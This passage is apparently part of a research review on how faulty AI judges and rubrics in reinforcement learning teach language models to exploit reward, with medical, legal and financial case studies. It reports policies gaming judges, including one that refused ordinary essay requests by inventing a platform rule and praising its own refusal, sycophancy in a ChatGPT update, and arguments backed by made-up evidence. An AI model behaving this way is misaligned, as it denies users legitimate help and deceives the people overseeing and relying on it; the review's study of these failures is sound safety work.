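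They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for correct tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's score peaked early at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, while the scores from the judge kept rising. This was a single run, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already derived scaling laws for this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023).

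In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong answer keys, which produce the same wrong verdict every time. For 12,769 mathematics problems, they used mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they were going to train, as the answer keys. Earlier researchers had reported that training on such keys did little harm. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong keys were correct and removed those keys. The model trained on the remaining keys scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of benchmarks than one trained on correct keys.

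The model with wrong keys also earned an average reward 149 percent higher than the model with correct keys. Because all its keys were wrong, it earned these rewards by giving wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model for mistakes it was already inclined to make.

Both results can be true, as Gupta and Joshi also conclude, because Plesner and colleagues used errors that average out, while Zhu and Kang used errors that repeat and match the policy's own. This match affects what the policy learns to say. Zhu and Kang also trained the policy with random numbers as answer keys, which left it less accurate than before training. But the policy would seldom have produced those numbers by itself, so training had little chance to reinforce them as answers. Of the errors tested, keys taken from the policy's own mistakes most closely resemble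 a misconception that judge and policy share.

Zhu and Kang also tried adjusting the rewards to account for the error rate, but this did not help consistently, even when they used the true rate. An average rate does not show which questions the key gets wrong.

However, repeated errors do not always grow. Training can still reward them when their average rate is stable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked false positives from ordinary, incomplete software tests in three model families. The share of wrong programs that passed fell in one family and stayed level in the other two. Yet nearly half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on certain predictable tasks, while accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

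### From mathematics to factual claims

The formulas for J and for the odds are algebraic, so they apply to claims about drugs as well as to arithmetic, as long as their assumptions hold. It is less certain that the experimental results apply to other models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Zhu and Kang say they do not know whether their results extend to open-ended questions.

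A shared misconception has the properties that made errors exploitable in arithmetic. The policy already makes the false claim some of the time, and a judge that believes the claim will accept it fairly consistently. But a false claim about warfarin earns a reward only on questions about warfarin, whereas "python" earned one on every question. The policy will probably learn to give wrong answers on that subject and normal answers on others, so its overall accuracy will change little. A confident tone, if the judge generally prefers it, would be more like "Certainly", because it can earn rewards on any question.

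Judge errors may be more dangerous on factual questions than in mathematics, because some factual questions have only two possible answers. A hard math problem has many possible wrong answers, and a wrong key matches only one of them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used the policy's most common answer as the key. At the start, only 37 percent of the keys were right, but 92 percent of the rewards were, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong key and so correctly earned no reward. If a wrong key matches 10 percent of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, then a = 0.1, b = 1 and J = −0.1. Whether two drugs interact, however, is a yes-or-no question. If the judge has the wrong answer, it accepts every wrong response and rejects every right one, so J = −1, and training pushes the model toward the false claim as strongly as a perfect judge would push it toward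 the truth.

This is an inference from the formula and from experiments with numerical answers. The most direct test so far comes from rubric training on medical questions, where researchers tracked which wrong claims a weak judge ended up rewarding.

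## Experiments in which models learned what the judge got wrong

A policy trained by a faulty judge may learn to make false statements or to write answers that score well without being any better. Both raise the judge's score, so researchers can't tell them apart by the score alone. Four groups of researchers have trained language models with realistic rewards and checked the results against a more reliable measure than the training reward. OpenAI has also described a case from its own product.

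### Credit for things the answer did not say

For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four separate runs. Two runs used about 12,500 medical questions and two used about 19,800 science questions, and each question had its own rubric. In each field, one run had a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other had a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

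Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 percent of the medical criteria and 19.8 percent of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5 percent in both fields. These are shares of all verdicts, so the false-positive rates are higher.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected 25 steps earlier. They then calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

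| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65 percent is a share of the credit gained in the last 25 steps, not of the trained model's statements, and some of that credit probably comes from criteria that flip back and forth by chance. The rise in the share is more informative than its level. Late in training, the policy had probably met most of the criteria it could meet, so more of the remaining gains came from the judge's mistakes. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, starting near 39 percent and rising by about 25 points.

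With the weak medical judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept climbing. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316. Training with the weak judge still improved the policy overall, but the last half of the training made it worse.

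A language model sorted the 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36 percent, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29 percent, the answer addressed the right topic or a related idea but didn't make the required claim. One criterion, for example, requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. An answer that mentions only the rise in plasma volume is incomplete but true. Most of the wrong credit therefore went to incomplete or vague answers, and the study does not show how much went to false claims. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

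The panel is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. The gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. With the weak judges, it stopped shrinking around when the panel's score peaked.

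Each setting had only one training run, and the panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. Some of the credit that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct.

### A better judge does not repair a bad rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out what makes it worse. The same researchers used 500 questions to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of the questions when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when it compared the answers without the rubric.

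| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A factual correctness score of 5 means an answer contains one or two incorrect claims, and a 3 means it contains three or four. The fall from 4.85 to 4.00 therefore amounts to roughly one more incorrect claim per answer.

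The likely reason is how the rubrics distribute their weight. About 90 percent of it rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 3.6 percent depends on whether the answer's statements are correct. The rubrics have about 26 criteria each, so an average criterion carries about 4 percent of the weight. Even with a perfect judge, meeting one more criterion therefore adds slightly more to the score, on average, than a false statement can take away. Further false statements may not lower the score, because a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" fails at the first one.

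The policy changed as these weights would suggest. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the share of safety-disclaimer criteria it met rose from 26 to 60 percent. It made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Across training, meeting more of the criteria that reward content was associated with more incorrect claims per answer, but not with a higher share of incorrect claims.

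The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers told the panel to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, and this instruction favored the original model. On HealthBench questions, the rating for factual correctness fell by only 0.42 and the overall rating by 0.24. The researchers call their evidence correlational because they did not train a policy on a rebalanced rubric. The decline was smaller with a better judge. When GPT-5.4 alone compared the answers, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. But the higher HealthBench score under the strong judge doesn't show that the answers became more accurate, because 76 percent of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics is for content that an answer should contain.

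### Wrong answer keys in medicine

Comparing answers with a reference helps only if the reference is right. *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a public dataset of about 11,000 patient notes. Each note comes with a medical score to calculate, such as the patient's risk of stroke, and a reference answer. The dataset's creators used GPT-4 to extract the necessary values from each note, then calculated the score with their own programs. Other researchers have since used the dataset to train models as well as to test them.

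Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro web search and a code interpreter, had it calculate each score from scratch five times, and kept an answer if at least four attempts agreed. This produced new keys for 887 of the 1,047 test questions. The original key differed from the new one by more than 5 percent on 220 of them, and on another 66 Gemini concluded that the score could not sensibly be calculated for that patient. By this count, 32 percent of the 887 original keys were probably wrong. One question asked how much fluid to give a patient that was a 1.1-kilogram cat. In another case, GPT-4 may have mistaken hemoglobin for albumin when reading a note. A program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, added one value twice.

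Three physicians recalculated the answers to 50 of the test questions on which the two keys disagreed most, without seeing either key. Their answers matched the new key on 37 questions and the original key on 10.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B twice with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions in the same order, changing only the keys that determined the reward. When both models were graded by the new keys, the one trained on those keys scored 71.4 percent and the one trained on the original keys scored 62.6 percent, a gap of 8.7 points before rounding. They found a similar difference in all nine combinations of training settings they tried.

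This is direct evidence that wrong references change what a model learns, but the gap may overstate the medical harm. Gemini produced both the new training keys and the final test keys, so part of the gap may come from learning Gemini's conventions, such as which version of a guideline to follow. Much of the rest could come from abstention. On 7.4 percent of the test questions, the new key was that the score could not be calculated, and the original keys gave the policy no reason to learn that response. These questions could explain up to 7.4 of the 8.7 points.

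Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not strictly apples-to-apples". The result supports their main claim that errors in the keys do not cancel out over thousands of examples. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model learned the wrong values themselves. That would require checking how often its mistakes matched the original keys.

### Answers that other judges also overrate

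Developers often check whether a policy's score is inflated by having a stronger judge grade the policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that this check can fail. They used GPT-OSS-120B as their standard of quality and had it score answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. The researchers used the small judges to train policies and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

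Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and giving a judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B did not prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose too, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the outputs of a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests, even though the policies appeared to be improving on both scores. Asked for a short essay about habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade such writing, made up a policy to that effect, and added a note praising its own refusal. It did this consistently in the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

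GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also gave these outputs high scores. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6 percent on its creative-writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent, but only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's other, harder prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2 percent on the harder ones. It inserted extra requirements into its own answers, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request. GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect the first policy's refusals after the researchers added warnings about them to its instructions.

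Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted this. The reasoning judge that led to the refusals agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly less (0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement) than a larger judge that did not reason (0.878). A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on GPT-OSS-120B's scores alone, the policies trained with those judges again scored well only with the training judge.

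The two other base models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard-V2, so the result may depend on the base model. The made-up platform rules are false, but the study measured scores and did not count how often a trained model said something false.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

People can also accept a persuasive wrong answer. In the question-answering part of their experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a policy based on Llama-2-7B to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, and another from general preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers then gave 35 hired evaluators three minutes with the story to decide which answer was right.

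Accuracy barely changed, but the evaluators' approval rose by 6.0 points with the first reward model and 9.4 points with the second. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 points with each reward model. The trained policies defended wrong choices with selective or made-up evidence.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), a critique in the blog track of a machine-learning conference, argues that much of this result comes from flaws in the setup. The critics inspected the code and found that neither reward model saw the story during training. Each scored only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could judge whether an argument sounded right but not whether it was true. The policy saw only the first 482 tokens of stories that average about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent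 of the questions could not be answered from that excerpt. Because the policy had to choose an answer, it could usually only guess and defend the guess. When the critics repeated the original training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

The critics then gave the policy and the general reward model the full story. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions, had the policy reason before it answered, and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. This time accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the reward.

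In another run, the critics kept the new model and instructions but withheld the full story again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had disappeared even without the full story. The missing text explains why the policy could not learn the right answers, but the new model or the new instructions stopped accuracy from falling. If reward hacking means only that the reward rises without a matching gain in quality, this run still shows it.

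The original researchers told the critics that they had limited the information intentionally, because people who grade answers often cannot read a long text either. The critics reply that the paper doesn't mention this choice, and that a developer would consider it a serious bug.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so the finding that people accepted more of the trained policy's wrong answers still stands. But it is no longer good evidence that RLHF has this effect when the reward model and the policy have the relevant text. It does show that when they lack the text, arguments that raise the reward model's score can also persuade people who have the story but little time. A judge that grades medical answers without a reference is in a similar position, except that it may remember the facts.

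The critique affects the programming part of the experiment less. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics did not rerun this part, so it is unclear how much the missing text affected the result.

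### A changed reward in ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

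A hypothetical example shows how giving more weight to users' ratings can shift the reward from a frank answer to a flattering one. Suppose the primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10 percent of the reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.63. If they make up 30 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.65.

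OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one was poorly suited to revealing a problem with those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

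The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI reports no measurement of factual errors, so its account does not show that GPT-4o made more false statements. Still, a model that lacks frankness may well confirm users' false beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models often favor answers that do.

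### Learned falsehoods and inflated scores

To prove that a judge's error taught a model a falsehood, researchers need to find a false claim that the judge accepts, confirm from an independent source that it is false, and show that the model makes the claim more often than a copy trained with the error corrected. If a stronger judge gives the model a lower score than the training judge does, this proves only that the training score is inflated.

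Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment still comes closest to this standard, because the model earned its rewards by giving the wrong answers in its answer keys. In medicine, Ye and colleagues trained a copy of their model with corrected keys, but their accuracy figures don't show whether the model trained with the uncorrected keys repeated the errors in them. The rubric experiment found more incorrect claims after training, but it included no comparison run using a rubric that penalizes them properly. Liu and colleagues demonstrated inflated scores, and OpenAI described a model that users rated well for the wrong reasons.

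The results of Wen and colleagues fit neither description neatly, because their policy gave about as many wrong answers after training as before, but people believed more of them. A developer who counted only the wrong answers would have missed that increase.

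## What a single score hides in safety-critical work

When a developer adds several judgments into one number, a dangerous answer can get the highest score even if the judge grades every part correctly. One wrong figure in an answer about a medicine can kill someone, but it counts as only one item among many in the sum.

### How a tenfold overdose can win

In this invented example, a user asks how much of a medicine to take, and the judge checks each answer against four weighted criteria. Answer A gives the right dose and useful follow-up advice, but it is unclear and explains nothing. Answer B is clear and well explained, and it includes the follow-up advice, but it recommends ten times the right dose.

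| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clarity | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Follow-up advice | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 15 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

The judge made no mistake, yet the answer with the overdose scores higher. If the policy wrote only these two answers, GRPO would give B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1. If the judge also missed the overdose, B would score 1.0, but the advantages would stay the same because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. With this pair, training therefore pushes the policy toward the overdose equally hard whether or not the judge detects it.

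The judge's accuracy matters again if the policy also writes an answer C that meets all four criteria. If the judge detects the overdose, the advantages are −1.02 for A, −0.34 for B and +1.36 for C. If the judge misses it, they are −1.41 for A and +0.71 for both B and C.

The developer could give the dose more weight. A beats B once the dose is worth more than 7 points. For a correct dose to beat an overdose whatever else the two answers contain, the dose must be worth more than all the other criteria combined. Those add up to 10 points here, so the dose would have to make up more than half of the total. An average criterion in the Scale AI researchers' medical rubrics makes up about 4 percent.

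The real weights can also differ from the stated ones if the judge gives partial marks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may correctly separate met from unmet criteria but by different margins, so that criteria with equal weights contribute unequally to the total. Suppose the judge gives a right dose 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, but gives clear writing 0.9 and unclear writing 0.1. If the dose has a weight of 5 and clarity a weight of 3, getting the dose right adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 point, while writing clearly adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

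### What the number leaves out

A score of 0.67 doesn't show which claim was wrong, so the training algorithm treats the wrong dose like the rest of answer B. It doesn't show how severe the error was, since a slightly low dose would have lost the same 5 points. It doesn't show how sure the judge was, because 0.67 could equally mean that the judge was 67 percent confident in the whole answer. It also doesn't show that the explanation and clear writing made up for the overdose.

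Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, build a general explanation of reward hacking on this loss of detail, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What developers want from an answer depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. If z stands for all of them, the judge's score is

$$e = C(z)$$

where C compresses the features into a single number. Very different answers can get the same score. For example, a flawed judge might score a valid proof and a made-up argument equally.

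According to the hypothesis, compressing quality into a single score creates blind spots, where the score stays high while real quality falls. Training then pushes the policy into these blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. When the policy and the judge adapt to each other, they may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

But compression does not have to cause harm. Wang and colleagues also write the true objective as a single number, and they call a reward misspecified if it does not rank answers in the same order as that objective. By this definition, a score that always ranked the right dose above the overdose would be sound, however much detail it left out. Their survey uses the hypothesis to organize earlier findings but gives no way to calculate how much a particular score will mislead.

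### Strengths that pay for failures

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives evidence that policies do learn to make up for important failures with easy successes. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with the usual weighted sum of rubric verdicts as the reward. They then scored its answers on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses the benchmark's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses separate physician criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

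Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer not bury the referral in text.

The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

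The researchers tested whether the sum was responsible by keeping the wording of the criteria and changing only how the verdicts were combined. When a group of criteria earned credit only if the answer met all of them, appropriateness reached 34.9, about a third of the way back to its original level. Making the answers 42 percent shorter left it at 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. The sum therefore explains part of the fall, but other causes probably contribute. The effect also depends on the field. Appropriateness rose by 16 points when the researchers trained a policy on writing tasks with the same kind of sum.

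A language model rather than a clinician applied the physicians' criteria, and appropriateness does not measure how many claims are false. Still, two judges that compared medical answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in 94 percent.

Safety engineers have examined the same problem in systems that would advise hospital staff. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which one language model assesses a patient's risks before surgery. Specialist models write their own assessments, and a judge scores how well these agree with the first model's. An assessment might miss that a patient was once treated with bleomycin, a cancer drug. Even years after treatment, the high oxygen levels used during a general anesthetic can cause severe lung damage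 in these patients, and many of the reported cases were fatal.

Critical items make up 30 percent of the judge's score. If the assessment misses one major item, its mark for critical items cannot exceed 0.4. An otherwise perfect assessment could still get 82 points out of 100 (70 + 30 × 0.4), the second-best of four grades. The design therefore caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person. But the cap applies only if the specialist model finds the risk. If the specialist model also overlooks the bleomycin, the two assessments agree and the score can be high.

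Clegg and colleagues report no error rates for the system. They conclude that developers need both evidence for each weight and an argument that a high mark on one measure cannot undermine the safety of the overall judgment.

### Judging how bad an error is

A false-positive rate counts every accepted error equally. Suppose two judges each grade 100 wrong answers, of which 95 contain minor errors and five contain potentially fatal ones. One judge accepts only five answers with minor errors, and the other accepts only the five with potentially fatal errors. Both have a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

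Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this difference in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. Their review of 49 studies is separate from the review of 134 studies by Li, Li and colleagues. In the test, called severity calibration, researchers give the judge cases with known errors, from minor to life-threatening, to see whether it treats them differently. The test is part of MedJUDGE, a set of requirements for AI judges in healthcare that become stricter as the risk to patients rises. None of the 49 studies had tested severity calibration.

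A researcher could make three copies of a correct answer, then misspell the drug name in one, lower the dose slightly in another and raise it to a tenfold overdose in the third. A judge that deducted 0.1 from each copy's score would detect every error but penalize the overdose no more than the misspelling.

MedJUDGE is a proposal that still needs testing. It sets no pass mark for severity calibration, and Li, Akhtar and colleagues rate the risk of skipping that test as "high" in one place and "critical" in another. The difference matters because, for moderate-risk uses, only an untested critical property blocks deployment.

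High overall agreement cannot replace such a test. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three leading models graded the severity of what AI agents did when attackers tried to misuse them. Each model matched the reference grade exactly in more than 85 percent of cases. But all three rated all of the most severe cases two levels too low, because they graded the worst single action and missed that a later step had escalated it. Their other errors were more often ratings that were too high.

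Judges may also avoid the ends of a scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with human graders on school essays marked out of 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. If a judge of medical answers did the same, the worst answers would get more reward than they should.

A judge with such a weakness is a single point of failure if it alone determines the reward. More judges help less than one might expect if they share the weakness. Li, Akhtar and colleagues estimate how often the majority of three judges is wrong when each judge errs with probability p and their errors have a correlation of r:

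$$P \approx P_0 + r\,(p - P_0), \qquad P_0 = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With p = 0.15, the majority is wrong 6.1 percent of the time if errors are independent and 11.4 percent of the time if r = 0.6, which they consider a plausible worst case for models of the same family.

### Planted errors in clinical records

Planting known errors is the most direct way to find the errors a judge misses. Ghafouri (2026) did this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* using MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which AI agents look up patient data and draft orders in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs, most of them by two AI agents and the rest scripted. Every run had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based program that checked each step. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one of eight types of error, and had six open-weight models judge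 all the runs.

The main measure is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of correct runs it flags. This equals J, the index that determines the direction of training when errors are random. The table shows how J changed as the judges received more information while the instruction to examine each step stayed the same.

| Shown to the judge | J for errors that leave the final answer unchanged | J for errors that change it | Correct runs flagged |
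|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the health-record data it received | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. Adding the health-record data to the agent's actions raised overall J by 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning gave no further benefit and lowered detection of misreported clinical values by 18 percentage points, possibly because the reasoning can repeat a wrong value as if it were right.

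The next table shows what each kind of check detected when the judges had all the information.

| Planted error | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
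| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Clinical value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check because it examines only answers and orders, which skipping the check doesn't change. Its J for this error is zero, so a policy trained on its verdicts would have no incentive to do the check. Agents already skip it occasionally. In nine of the 587 unmodified runs that the grader accepted, the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the result that justified the decision.

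The majority vote hides differences between the judges. MedGemma 27B, a medically trained version of Gemma 3 27B, failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. On J alone, MedGemma looks only moderately worse than Gemma, at 0.73 compared with 0.81. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that medical training does not guarantee a safer judge.

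Ghafouri read 40 "safe" verdicts and found that nine of the explanations acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. A reward that used only the verdict would lose that information. The judges were also bad at reporting their uncertainty. The prompt asked for the probability that the run was unsafe, but many judges gave a high number alongside a "safe" verdict.

The best single judge had a J of 0.81, and combining all six raised it only to about 0.85 because their errors overlapped. Combining the majority vote with the rule-based checker worked better, detecting 97 percent of the planted errors. The two methods complement each other, since the checker caught every skipped check but never detected wrong codes. The result probably overstates how well the combination would work in practice, because the study selected only correct runs that had passed the checker, so the checker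 could not raise a false alarm on them. Real errors may also differ from the eight types that Ghafouri planned for.

The study has other limits. It uses one simulated record system and short tasks, and 32 of the 34 correct runs with medication orders came from scripts. Ghafouri assigned severity by rule, without clinician review. Above all, the study measures detection and does not train a policy, so its detection rates might not hold during a training run.

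### Law, finance and engineering

Other fields offer little comparable evidence. Researchers in law and finance have mostly measured how well AI judges agree with experts, which doesn't show whether a judge catches the errors that matter most.

In law, the results depend on the task. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge on questions about statutes and supplied the official answers. Its figures imply that the judge accepted about 3 percent of wrong answers and rejected 15 percent of right ones. But in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o gave written answers to a Polish legal exam consistently higher scores than the examining committee did. GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis but still overlooked many weaknesses the committee found. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that judges sometimes treat similar but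 distinct legal concepts as the same, which may explain why GPT-4o missed them.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, suggests that AI judges may be less reliable on text written by language models, which is what they grade during training. By one statistical test, an AI judge could replace a human expert in grading solutions written by people, but not those written by language models. The study had too few reviewers to settle the point.

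The agreement figures for finance are encouraging, but they don't show whether the remaining disagreements concern a formatting choice or a misstated debt. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), the majority vote of three models matched that of three financial analysts on 90 percent of 4,052 rubric items. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, found that its better judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.60, compared with 0.59). A rubric seems to help a great deal. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between a judge's scores and expert grades was 0.20 without a rubric and 0.63 with one.

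Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, measured the severity of errors directly, using 10,000 questions from eight fields, including law and finance. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6 percent of the questions wrong, but DeepSeek's error count fell more slowly as severity rose. An error rate alone would make the two models look equally risky. The finding is tentative because four of the study's eight pre-registered checks failed. In one of them, the ranking of the models changed greatly when Wang used a coarser severity scale.

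Clegg and colleagues come closest for engineering. They set out what a safety argument for a judge would have to prove, but they do not measure how often judges miss dangerous errors.

### Every update needs a number

Some researchers conclude that developers should not use a single reward at all. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) responded to an earlier paper that considered maximizing a single numerical reward sufficient for intelligence. They argue for methods that pursue several objectives explicitly. They say that even if a single reward can produce intelligent behavior in some cases, using one to develop artificial general intelligence carries an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behavior. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) argues more mildly that weighted sums of objectives can compete with other methods but may fall short when safety requires hard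 limits.

One argument for a single score is that the algorithm must eventually raise or lower an answer's probability by a specific amount. Separate judgments about dose, clarity and explanation must be combined into one number before the algorithm can change the policy's weights.

Developers can delay combining the rewards into one score. *GDPO* (2026) points out that GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the total, so quite different combinations of rewards can produce identical advantages. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves the same for weighted sums. GDPO instead calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. But the update still uses one combined advantage for each answer, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shows.

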